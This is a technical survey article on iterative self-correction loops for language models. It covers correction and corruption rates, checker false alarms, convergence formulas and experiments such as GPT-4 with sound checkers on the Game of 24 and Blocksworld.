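# When External Checks Help or Harm Iterated Language-Model Outputs

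## What an iterative loop is and what can check it

A large language model's first answer to a hard problem is often wrong. Many applications therefore run the model in a loop in which it answers, something checks the answer, and the model revises it. Programmers let a model rewrite code until the code passes its tests. Developers of AI agents, systems in which a model plans and acts through software tools, have a plan checked before the agent carries it out. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of revision as "inference refinement" rather than training, because it changes the answer but not the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets).

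A loop can also make answers worse. A model asked to look for problems in its own correct answer may report one that does not exist and then change the answer to fix it.

In each round, or pass of the loop, the model receives its earlier output, with or without feedback, and produces a new one. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that a round makes right, and the corruption rate, γ, is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. An external check is a test of the output by something other than the model that wrote it, such as a program, a retrieved source, another model or a person. In self-correction, the model judges its own output without outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this "intrinsic" self-correction, since many authors use "self-correction" for any loop in which a model revises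 its own work, including loops that use tools.

### One problem from first answer to last

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers, using basic arithmetic and parentheses, to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and the model's first answer is 4 × 7 − 8 + 8. A short program confirms that each given number is used once, calculates a value of 28 and rejects the answer. The system then sends the model the problem, the failed attempt and a sentence stating that the expression equals 28, not 24. The model's next answer is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The program calculates 24, so the system stops and returns the expression.

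Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4 through loops of this kind for up to 15 rounds. They checked answers to the puzzle with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. When an expression had unbalanced parentheses, GPT-4 received feedback that the expression was malformed.

A sound checker never passes a wrong output and never rejects a right one. Soundness is always relative to a particular requirement, and it is easy to achieve when arithmetic can check that requirement. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for texts with an exact number of words that also kept certain words or phrases. After each draft, a program returned the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The loop ended at the first draft that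 met every requirement, or after eight revisions. The program counts words without error, but it does not measure the quality of the text.

### Choices that studies often vary together

Iterative loops differ in what does the checking, what the check returns, when the check happens, which parts of the history the model sees, and whether an accepted answer can still change. A study that replaces a model's self-critique with a compiler usually changes several of these at once, so a difference in accuracy has several possible explanations.

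*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, lists as possible checkers the model itself, stronger models, smaller models with special training, code interpreters, proof assistants, search engines, people and answer keys. Answer keys are unusual because people with real questions don't have them. Programs have been used as checkers the longest. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) traces the pattern of repeated checking and revision to formal methods and program synthesis, where engineers revised candidate designs until an automatic checker reported success.

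The check may return a bare verdict, the location of an error, a written critique, or the right answer. *FormalRx* (2026) compares two kinds of feedback for translating mathematical statements into a language that a computer can verify. The test used a sample of 100 problems and allowed up to three rounds of refinement. One version of the loop gave the model the type of error, its location and a corrected statement, while the other reported only that the translation was incorrect. The more a check returns, the more of the model's work it does, and if it returns the answer, a higher score may show little more than an ability to copy. Correct feedback also does not always help. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of programs that draw figures, attributes some failures to feedback that was right but too vague or incomplete to act on.

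A long critique can also be wrong in more ways than a verdict, such as by identifying the faulty line correctly but proposing the wrong fix. Feedback or context that contains both correct and incorrect information is mixed input, and the model has to separate the two.

A check can be one-off (in a single round), periodic (at fixed intervals), or continuous (in every round). In a loop of nine rounds with a check in every third, the model revises on its own judgment in the other six. An experiment that changes how often checks run therefore also changes how much the model corrects itself, unless the model keeps its answer fixed between checks. Some systems check individual steps while the model is still writing its answer, which Kamoi and colleagues distinguish from correcting a finished answer. In others, the schedule depends on the results of the checks. *Complex Problem Solving in Large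 Language Models* (2026) describes loops in which a failed check can lead to a revision, a fresh attempt, or a return to an earlier partial solution.

What the model sees of earlier rounds affects how well a loop works. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full record of attempts and feedback in some loops and only the original problem in others. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a loop between these extremes, which carries forward three compact stores of findings about a program. When its developers added raw counterexamples (concrete cases in which a proposed property fails), performance often dropped, particularly with smaller models. They suspect that the longer prompt made the useful information harder to pick out.

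Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of history more cleanly. They took loops that had begun to repeat earlier drafts and continued each one twice from the same draft and report, once with the earlier dialogue and once without it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, removing the dialogue raised the share of loops that produced a new draft by 42.2 percentage points, but final success rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7 percent. With other models and tasks, removing the dialogue sometimes made repetition worse. Removing it can help some models stop repeating drafts, but it doesn't ensure that they make the right edit.

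Finally, an accepted answer may leave the loop or stay open to revision. In the Game of 24, it left the loop, so later rounds could not make it worse. A system that always runs five rounds keeps sending the answer back for revision even if it is correct, and each round could introduce an error.

### False alarms and false acceptances

Most checkers are not sound, and they can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the checker rejects a correct output, and a false acceptance occurs when it passes an incorrect one. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Stechly and colleagues call a false alarm a "false negative", while Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) call it a false rejection in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*.

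If the loop stops once a check accepts an output, a false acceptance makes a wrong output final because no later round can correct it. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* calls false acceptance especially harmful for this reason and recommends caution before stopping. If later rounds can still revise accepted outputs, a false acceptance loses only one round's chance to correct the error.

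When a checker raises a false alarm, it sends a right answer back to the model, which may return it unchanged, wasting a little computing time, or may spoil it. How often the model spoils it varies enormously, and Wu and colleagues measured damage rates as high as about 94 percent of valid plans. They also describe how a false alarm and a missed error can combine. The checker rejects a valid plan, the model breaks it while trying to repair it, and the checker then accepts the broken version. The final record shows a rejection, a repair and an acceptance, the same as after a successful correction.

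The balance between the two errors depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. In a hypothetical example, 80 of a model's 100 outputs are right, and a checker rejects 10 percent of right outputs and passes 25 percent of wrong ones. The model spoils half of the right outputs that come back to it and repairs 40 percent of the wrong ones. The checker sends back eight right outputs, of which the model spoils four, and 15 wrong outputs, of which it repairs six. The round ends with 82 right outputs, a correction rate of 30 percent and a corruption rate of 5 percent. If the model starts with 95 right outputs and the rates stay the same, it spoils nearly five and repairs one or two, and accuracy falls to about 92 percent.

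If those two rates stayed constant and every output remained open to revision, both batches would approach the same accuracy, about 86 percent, which is the loop's limiting accuracy. This would be an improvement for the weaker model but a loss for the stronger one. Stechly and colleagues found that performance declined when GPT-4 checked its own work, and they attribute much of the decline to false alarms. With a sound checker, performance improved.

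### Stopping on the true answer

Two examples from Huang and colleagues show why the stopping rule matters. In one, a man eats two yogurts a day, and the model must work out what he spends in 30 days if four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When asked to review its answer and find problems, it incorrectly identified a mistake and changed the total to $37.50. In the other, a host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, to allow for absences, at $2 a bag. The model first subtracted the absent guests twice and got $18, but on review it found the error and gave the right answer, $24.

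If an experimenter uses the answer key to end the loop as soon as the answer is right, the gift bags count as a success and the yogurt error never appears, because the loop stops at $75. The corruption rate in such a study is zero by construction, so accuracy cannot fall from round to round, even if the model would have changed right answers to wrong ones had the loop continued. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on grade-school mathematics with and without the key. Its accuracy rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent when the key was used to stop the loop, and fell to 89.0 percent after two rounds without it.

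Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. Stechly and colleagues point out that with *n* options, even a very simple program will reach the right one after at most *n* − 1 rejections if it never repeats a guess. Some of the gain in such an experiment comes from eliminating options, which doesn't require understanding the error.

Stopping at success is not always a flaw. The curves that Jiang and colleagues report also cannot fall, because no finished draft went back for revision. On the word-count task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement in 5.2 percent of first drafts and in 99.6 percent of cases by the eighth revision. A user could get this result in practice, because anyone can run a word counter. The curves do not show how often the model would have spoiled a finished draft by revising it.

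### Early gains and the 2024 survey

Loops in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers attracted wide interest in 2023, when researchers reported substantial gains from several new methods. Self-Refine had one model alternate between critique and revision. RCI prompting applied much the same process to arithmetic and computer tasks, and Reflexion had a model write down lessons from failed attempts. Huang and colleagues challenged these results later that year. Kamoi and colleagues later reviewed the wider literature and traced many of the gains to the design of the evaluations.

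Two of the three methods relied on the answer key. RCI skipped revision whenever the first answer was correct, which the survey says "unfairly ignores" the correct answers that revision would have made wrong. Reflexion built its feedback on a comparison with the true answer. The third method, Self-Refine, used sound prompts for revision, but some of its prompts for the first answer were poor and even contained examples with wrong labels. Huang and colleagues had already shown how much a poor first prompt can matter, using a Self-Refine task in which the model had to write text that included 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly require all of them, and Self-Refine reported that coverage rose from 44 to 67 percent after revision. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the first answer alone covered 81.8 percent, and revision lowered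 that to 75.1 percent.

After setting such cases aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study that showed a model improving its best first answers on general tasks using feedback it produced through prompting alone. They allow for exceptions where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. Large-scale additional training also helped, often with more than 100,000 examples of feedback. Otherwise, correction worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as from a code interpreter. They conclude that the bottleneck is producing the feedback, because models can generally use good feedback once they have it.

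That last claim now seems too optimistic to hold in general. Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models complete and correct feedback on three families of writing constraints, and average success after eight revisions ranged from 17.4 percent for the weakest model to 99.8 percent for the strongest.

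## Mathematical models of repeated correction

Simple algebra relates a loop's accuracy to its correction and corruption rates. This relationship explains why the same procedure can help a weak model and harm a strong one. If the rates are fixed, accuracy can rise and fall only in certain patterns.

### The arithmetic of a single round

Let p₀ be the accuracy before a round and p₁ the accuracy after it. Corrections add *c* times the share of wrong outputs, 1 − p₀, and corruptions remove γ times the share of right ones, p₀. Nothing else affects accuracy, so

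p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that the equation is an accounting identity, not a theory of how models behave. If an experimenter scores the same outputs by the same rule before and after a round, the equation holds exactly for those outputs, whatever caused the changes. It becomes an empirical claim only when someone uses rates from one set of problems to predict results on another.

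Accuracy rises if the gain from corrections is larger than the loss from corruptions. Rearranging the identity gives the break-even condition:

c > γp₀/(1 − p₀)

Suppose a round corrects 40 percent of wrong outputs (*c* = 0.40) and spoils 5 percent of correct ones (γ = 0.05). If accuracy starts at 0.70, the round corrects 12 percent of all outputs and spoils 3.5 percent, so accuracy rises to 0.785. If accuracy starts at 0.95, few outputs are wrong, so corrections add only 2 percentage points while corruption removes 4.75, and accuracy falls to 0.9225. The round would have to correct 95 percent of the wrong outputs to break even.

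The multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) is 3 when initial accuracy is 0.75 and 19 when it is 0.95. At 0.95, a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, loses more right answers than fixing every error would gain. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), which calls the corruption rate HarmRate and the correction rate RecoveryRate, describes this as a base-rate effect. A model with high initial accuracy has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to repair. For the same reason, a loop's gain on a hard benchmark is weak evidence of how it would do on an easy one unless the experimenters report both rates.

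### What GPT-4's totals leave open

Many papers report only total accuracy before and after revision. Reitich worked out how much one can infer from such totals, using the GPT-4 experiment by Huang and colleagues on 200 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. GPT-4 got 191 right at first and 183 after one round of self-correction, so it changed eight more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

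Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the round corrected between zero and nine of them and spoiled between eight and 17 right answers. This puts the corruption rate between 4.2 and 8.9 percent, but the correction rate could be anything from zero to 100 percent. The totals are consistent with GPT-4 correcting all nine errors and spoiling 17 right answers, or correcting none and spoiling eight. These two cases would call for different remedies.

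The run that used the answer key ended with 195 right answers, a gain of four. Because the procedure never reopened a right answer, the gain must consist of exactly four corrections and no corruptions. If the run without the key also made four corrections, it must have made 12 corruptions. But its number of corrections may differ, because the run with the key sent back only wrong answers and allowed up to two rounds, and GPT-4 sampled its answers with some randomness in both runs. Finding the actual counts for the run without the key would require a record of each answer before and after revision.

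### Many rounds at constant rates

Now suppose that *c* and γ stay the same in every round and that every output remains open to revision. Accuracy after round *t* consists of the right outputs that survived the round plus the wrong ones that it corrected:

Accₜ = (1 − γ)Accₜ₋₁ + c(1 − Accₜ₋₁) = c + (1 − c − γ)Accₜ₋₁

At one level of accuracy, corrections and corruptions cancel and a round changes nothing. If Upp stands for this level, then c(1 − Upp) = γUpp, which gives Upp = c/(c + γ). Subtracting Upp from both sides of the equation for Accₜ shows that each round multiplies the distance from Upp by 1 − c − γ. Writing α for this factor, the accuracy after *t* rounds is

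Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the law in this form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Acc₀ is the accuracy of the first answers, Upp is the limiting accuracy, and α is the fraction of the gap that remains after each round. They call the chance that a right answer stays right (1 − γ) the "confidence level" and the chance that a wrong answer becomes right (*c*) the "critique score". They had introduced both measures earlier in *Confidence v.s. Critique*.

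With rates of 0.40 and 0.05, Upp is 0.889 and α is 0.55. A model that starts at 0.70 rises to 0.785, 0.832 and 0.857 over three rounds, while one that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.923, 0.907 and 0.899. The break-even condition, *c* > γp₀/(1 − p₀), holds exactly when p₀ is below Upp. The label "Upp" is short for "upper bound", although it is a lower bound for the model that starts at 0.95.

The limit depends on the ratio of the two rates, and their sum determines how quickly accuracy approaches it. Rates of 0.04 and 0.005 give the same limit of 0.889, but with α = 0.955 the loop needs about 15 rounds to close half the gap between its current accuracy and the limit. A short experiment on such a loop would show accuracy slowly rising or falling but give little indication of the limit.

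Yang and colleagues tested the law on self-correction by repeating the question to the model. They estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round, then compared the predicted curve with measured accuracy over five rounds, averaging five sampled responses per question. They report that the curves match closely and that accuracy approached the predicted bound without passing it. The main results present this comparison in plots, without a numerical measure of error. The study covers only some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets, including all eight datasets with GLM4-9B and all eight models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Yang and colleagues left loops with external feedback to future work.

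They also artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0 to 100 percent, and each run converged to the same final accuracy. This is good evidence that the loop's final accuracy doesn't depend on its starting accuracy, but weaker evidence that one pair of rates describes a whole dataset. Even if every question had its own rates and its own limit, each would still reach that limit from any starting point, so the average would still settle at the same value.

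A sound checker that stops the loop at a right answer makes γ zero. The law then becomes Accₜ = 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵗ(1 − Acc₀), and accuracy tends to 100 percent as long as *c* is above zero. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by freezing each answer once it was right, and the measured curve again followed the prediction. When they instead added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama 3 8B became more likely to abandon right answers, and its accuracy on GSM8K declined toward a limit below its starting point.

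Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), independently developed a two-state model of the same process, in which an answer moves between "correct" and "incorrect" from one round to the next. They call *c* the error correction rate and γ the error introduction rate, and recommend another round only if *c*/γ exceeds Acc/(1 − Acc), which is the same break-even condition. They tested seven models on two mathematics datasets and a set of questions that require reasoning about strategy. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, did not change for o4-mini, and fell for the other four models, including GPT-5.

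Liu and Meng report that a corruption rate of about 0.5 percent separated the loops that helped from those that harmed. Algebraically, however, the tolerable corruption rate depends on both accuracy and the correction rate. At 90 percent accuracy, it is about 0.56 percent with a correction rate of 5 percent, but ten times higher with a correction rate of 50 percent. The reported boundary is better read as specific to these models and datasets, most of which probably combined high accuracy with few corrections.

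Their most useful result came from a prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising. The prompt reduced the model's corruption rate from 2 percent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A corruption rate of 2 percent can cause a loss of at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have accumulated over several rounds. The near-zero gain also fits the identity, because removing corruption prevents losses but doesn't correct wrong answers.

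### When α is negative

α is negative if *c* and γ add up to more than 1, which means that the model is more likely to end a round with a right answer if it started with a wrong one. Accuracy then jumps past its limit and comes back, each time by a smaller distance. With *c* at 0.9 and γ at 0.6, the limit is 0.60, and a loop that starts at 0.40 goes to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.625. In the extreme case of a model that reverses every answer to a yes/no question, both rates are 1 and accuracy alternates forever between two values.

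Yang and colleagues assume that α is positive because a model shown a right answer should be more likely to finish with a right answer than one shown a wrong answer. This is usually reasonable, but the assumption could fail if a prompt pushes the model to change its mind. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent, then rose to 41.8. If the rates are constant, accuracy can fall and then rise only if α is negative. A correction rate of about 46 percent and a corruption rate of about 64 percent would produce this pattern. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant and that the request for review biased the model toward choosing another option.

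GPT-4-Turbo shows the same pattern on GSM8K, where its accuracy falls from 91.5 to 88.0 percent and then rises to 90.0 percent. Here even a negative α can't explain the pattern, because solving for the rates gives a correction rate above 100 percent. Either the rates changed between the two rounds, or the rebound of four questions out of 200 was chance.

### How one round can help and many can hurt

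People who build loops sometimes find that the first revision improves accuracy and further revisions lower it again. Constant rates with a positive α cannot produce this pattern, because the change in round *t* is αᵗ⁻¹(1 − α)(Upp − Acc₀), and its sign depends only on Upp − Acc₀, which is the same in every round. Accuracy that starts below the limit rises by a smaller amount each round, and accuracy that starts above it falls every round.

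Accuracy can rise and then fall if the correction rates change between rounds. A model may fix its easy mistakes in the first round and have only hard ones left, or it may become more likely to find fault with correct answers. Suppose a model starts at an accuracy of 0.70, and in the first round it fixes 0.40 of its wrong answers and spoils 0.05 of its right ones. Accuracy rises to 0.785. If both rates are 0.10 in the second round, accuracy drops to 0.728. Real loops do drift in this way. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became worse at recognizing right answers over repeated self-correction.

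The rates can also be constant for each question but differ between questions. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Group A starts at an accuracy of 0.40 and has a limit of 0.80 and an α of 0.2, so it improves quickly. Group B starts at 0.95 and has a limit of 0.50 and an α of 0.9, so it gets worse slowly. Their average accuracy rises at first and then falls, even though each group moves in only one direction.

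| Round | Group A | Group B | Mean accuracy | Forecast from first-round totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.950 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.905 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.784 | 0.865 | 0.824 | 0.857 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.828 | 0.812 | 0.871 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

In the first two rounds, Group A's gains outweigh Group B's losses. By the third, Group A has almost nothing left to gain, and the mean begins to fall. The mean takes 21 rounds to drop below its starting value, so a team that compared only the first and last of five rounds would conclude that the loop works.

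The last column shows what an experimenter would predict after one round without knowing about the groups. Across all the questions, the first round corrects 59 percent of wrong answers and corrupts 8 percent of right ones. Under the law, these rates give a steady rise in accuracy to 0.878. But in the second round the overall correction rate falls to 49 percent and the corruption rate rises to 10 percent, even though each question's own rates stay the same. Wrong answers in Group A are easy to correct, so a growing share of the remaining wrong answers come from Group B, where they are harder to correct. A change in the overall rates between rounds therefore doesn't prove that the model's behavior has changed.

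The remedy depends on which explanation is true. If the model becomes worse at revising as the loop goes on, the loop should stop early. If the questions differ and the two groups can be told apart, it is better to keep revising Group A and leave Group B unrevised. This gives a mean of 0.875, compared with 0.824 when all revision stops after two rounds.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) divides errors into those a verifier can detect and those it cannot. The paper models systems in which a cheap model answers, a verifier screens the answers, and a stronger "teacher" model takes the rejected ones. Each round of training reduces the detectable errors by a fixed fraction, but the undetectable errors remain and set a minimum error rate. Suppose that 30 percent of outputs are wrong, that the verifier can never detect a third of these errors, and that each round corrects half of the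 remaining detectable errors. The total error rate falls from 30 percent to 20, 15 and 12.5 percent over three rounds, and it never drops below 10 percent.

This qualifies the result of 100 percent accuracy when γ is zero, because a checker that never raises a false alarm can still accept some kinds of error every time, and more rounds will not remove them. The paper adds that these blind errors can grow if the system trains on its own accepted answers, because wrongly accepted answers then become training labels.

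### Catching, fixing and breaking

The correction and corruption rates each combine something that the checker does with something that the model does. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, separates them into four rates:

- the catch rate, *k*, is the chance that the checker flags a wrong output;
- the fix rate, *r*, is the chance that the model repairs a wrong output once the checker has flagged it;
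- the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that the checker flags a right output;
- the breakage rate, *b*, is the chance that the model spoils a right output after a false alarm.

If outputs that pass the check stay as they are, then *c* = *kr* and γ = *fb*. (Dastidar uses *c* for the catch rate.) The loop helps when (1 − p₀)*kr* is greater than p₀*fb*. In the earlier hypothetical example, where the checker caught 75 percent of errors and the model repaired 40 percent of those, perfect detection would raise the correction rate only from 30 to 40 percent.

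*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the same equation and tests it on claims about molecular formulas. Initially, 22 percent of the claims were wrong. The checker caught 82 percent of these, and repair succeeded 97 percent of the time. With almost no damage from false alarms, the equation predicts a final error rate of 4.5 percent, and the measured rate was about 4 percent. Repair succeeded so often because the system inserted the reference value into the prompt for the new answer, so detection was the main limit on accuracy. For formation energy, only 28 percent of the claims that the checker flagged were wrong, so most of its flags put correct claims at risk.

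*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a system that gives flagged solutions a second attempt. Its derivation starts from the checker's precision, π, which is the share of flagged solutions that are wrong. Retries help when πr > (1 − π)b, or equivalently when π > b/(r + b), where r is the share of wrong solutions that retries repair and b is the share of right solutions that they break. On the training problems, r was 16.1 percent and b was 76.5 percent, so the checker needed a precision of 82.6 percent for retries to break even. In the main test, it needed 85.9 percent and achieved 87.6 percent.

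That margin of 1.7 points amounts to about eight additional correct answers over 540 retries. A perfect checker would have added at most 58 more, by the paper's estimate. Increasing the repair rate from about 12 to 50 percent, with the same imperfect checker, would have brought the total gain to 187 questions, or 14.1 percentage points. The two papers are consistent because *k* and *r* multiply, and the lower of the two offers more room for improvement. The model in the chemistry system received the right value and had little left to get wrong, while second attempts in the other system usually failed.

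A checker's precision depends not only on the checker but also on how often the model is right. The checker in the hypothetical example has a precision of 65 percent when the model's accuracy is 0.80, but only 28 percent when accuracy is 0.95, because nearly all the outputs it checks are then right. Break-even precision is 56 percent in both cases, which is why the loop helped the weaker model and harmed the stronger one. If a team upgrades its model and keeps its old checker, precision can fall below break-even without the team noticing.

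### Errors along a chain of steps

Agents often carry out tasks in which each step depends on the ones before. Unlike when revising one output over several rounds, a single uncorrected mistake can ruin the final result. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For example, if each step works 95 percent of the time, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60 percent of the time.

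Dastidar puts a check after each step. The new probability that a step is right is

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)kr

and the whole task succeeds with probability (p′)ⁿ. With a correction rate of 0.40 and a corruption rate of 0.01, the reliability of a step rises from 0.95 to 0.9605, and that of a ten-step task from 60 to 67 percent. With a corruption rate of 0.05 instead, each step drops to 0.9225 and the ten-step task succeeds only 45 percent of the time. A loss of less than 3 points per step has become a loss of about 15.

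Dastidar infers that checking becomes more valuable as the chain gets longer. This is true of the ratio of the success rate with checking to the rate without it, which keeps rising. The difference in percentage points rises at first and then falls. In the favorable example, it is about 7 points at ten steps and 9 at twenty, but only about 1 at a hundred, because chains that long almost always fail with or without checking. Very long chains need a much lower error rate per step before a check of this quality makes them usable.

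The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If an agent misunderstands the task at the start, its later steps may all be wrong for the same reason, and a checker that shares the misunderstanding may pass every one. Dastidar estimated the catch, fix and false-alarm rates in production for a commercial agent from his own company, Leni. He says that the data do not cleanly test the prediction about chain length.

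### Do measured rates carry over?

The convergence law and the chain formula depend on assumptions about the model, but the identity does not. The two most important assumptions are that rounds are memoryless and that the rates are stable. Rounds are memoryless if the next result depends only on whether the current output is right or wrong, and not on anything earlier. Rates are stable if figures from one round or set of problems apply to others.

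Yang and colleagues justify the memoryless assumption by pointing out that their loop gave the model only its most recent answer. This removes the direct influence of earlier attempts, but wrong answers can still differ in how easy they are to correct. A slip in multiplication and a misreading of the question both count as "wrong". If a loop repairs the slips first, the answers still wrong in round three are harder to correct than those in round one, even for the same question. *MarkovScale* (2026), which gives each question its own two-state chain, defends the assumption on practical grounds. It applies the assumption only to observed correctness, not to the reasoning behind it, and reports transition rates stable enough for accurate prediction.

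Yang and colleagues treat the two rates as reflections of a model's inherent abilities, and show that they stay nearly constant over several rounds for Llama 3 8B. Reitich disagrees, arguing that the rates belong to a particular operation on a particular set of tasks with particular inputs. In his experiments, the rates changed when he altered the input to a call. He also tested whether measured rates can predict new results.

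To test the predictions, Reitich generated three batches of arithmetic problems at five levels of structural depth, the number of layers of nested operations. In each trial, one model solved a problem alone and then again after receiving a worked solution. He estimated the rates from two batches and used them to predict accuracy in the third. When the solution came from a copy of the same model, predictions at each depth were off by an average of 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. When it came from a different model, the average error was 2.7 to 5.1 points, and the largest error was about 14 points.

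He then changed the mix of easy and hard problems without changing any of the answers. For Mistral working with solutions from Llama 3.2, a single pair of rates for all depths predicted the original, even mix to within 0.8 points on average, because overestimates at some depths canceled underestimates at others. When the test contained problems of only one depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each depth cut it to 3.8. As in the two-group example, rates from a mixed sample can look reliable until the mix changes.

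Knowing the rates can still prevent a bad decision. When Llama 3.2 received solutions from Mistral, the estimated rates predicted a loss at every depth. Always using the solutions would have lowered average accuracy from 84.9 to 64.9 percent, and a rule based on the estimates correctly excluded them. But this was an easy case, because the harm was large and the problems came with depth labels.

Ordinary benchmarks have no such labels. On GSM8K, Reitich used a different operation, in which Qwen 2.5 chose between two candidate answers from Llama 3.2. He looked for features of the question text that would separate problems with different rates. Length was almost no help. Of the six features he tried, the number of sentences worked best, and he used it to identify a group of long problems where choosing between candidates lowered accuracy by about 2 points. However, he selected that feature after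 looking at all six on the same data, and he calls the result exploratory.

His other tests examine composition, or whether rates measured for separate steps can be combined. If each of two rounds corrects 40 percent of wrong outputs and spoils 5 percent of right ones, 62 percent of initially wrong outputs should be right at the end. The first round corrects 40 percent, of which 95 percent survive the second, and the second round corrects 40 percent of the remaining 60. An experimenter can compare this figure with a direct count of outputs that started wrong and finished right. If the two differ by more than chance allows, knowing whether an output is right after the first round is not enough to predict what the second will do to it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the effects of different histories can cancel out.

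Reitich made this comparison on three batches of 600 problems. Mistral answered each problem alone, then again with a solution from Llama 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 kept or replaced the second answer. Within a batch, the combined and direct rates differed by 2.3 to 5.9 percentage points on average, and by up to 13 points for some groups of problems. When he estimated the rates for each step on two batches and tested them on the third, the average gap was 10 to 17 points. Weighting the results by how many problems had started right and how many wrong reduced the gap to 2 to 3 points, which suggests that much of the larger gap came from rates estimated on few cases.

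Predictions of final accuracy had the same weakness as before. In one held-out batch, predictions from a single set of rates were off by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 on the deepest arithmetic problems. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points. The chain also had only two operations in sequence, each different, so it does not test what happens when a model revises the same answer five or ten times. For a loop of that length, it is safest to treat the law's predictions as forecasts and check them against measured accuracy in later rounds, separately for each type of problem where possible.

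## Experiments in which the feedback is always correct

When a checker makes no mistakes, a wrong answer stays wrong only if the model fails to fix it. The catch rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0, so the correction rate *c* equals the fix rate *r*. Experimenters come close to this condition by choosing tasks that a program can check or by giving the checker the answer key. They can then measure how often models use correct feedback and how much its form matters.

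### GPT-4 with and without a sound checker

Stechly and colleagues compared a sound checker with self-checking on 100 problems from each of four tasks: the Game of 24, graph coloring, Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld. In graph coloring, the model gives each point of a network one of a few colors so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it lists the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but disguises the names of objects and actions. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and saw all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

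The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the last two columns, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the original question from scratch each time, until the program accepted an answer or GPT-4 ran out of attempts.

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as checker | Sound checker: verdict only | Sound checker: first error | Sound checker: all errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
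|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

When GPT-4 checked its own answers, accuracy began to fall immediately on three of the four tasks. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings (a false-alarm rate of 96 percent) and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its verdicts on colorings were right 72 percent of the time, worse than the 76 percent it would have scored by rejecting every coloring. In Blocksworld, its false-alarm rate was only about 15 percent, and self-checking raised accuracy from 40 to 55 percent.

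Some of the rejections contradicted GPT-4's own arithmetic. Given Game of 24 expressions that equaled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6 percent of them but accepted only 79.1 percent.

With the sound checker, accuracy rose over the rounds and then leveled off, ending above the single-answer score on every task. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of detail in the feedback often makes little difference. On three tasks, final accuracy differed by at most four points across the forms of feedback. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60 to 87 percent, a gap too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 100. A plan fails at a particular step, so knowing the first error may help the model decide which part to keep.

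With 15 fresh attempts, GPT-4 achieved at least 60 percent of the improvement that the best form of feedback had produced on each task. With 25, it beat every feedback loop except the two that gave detailed feedback in Blocksworld. Each fresh attempt also takes less compute, because the prompt does not include a growing history. But the gain depends on the checker. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers instead of having a program pick out a correct one, accuracy was within two points of a single answer on every task.

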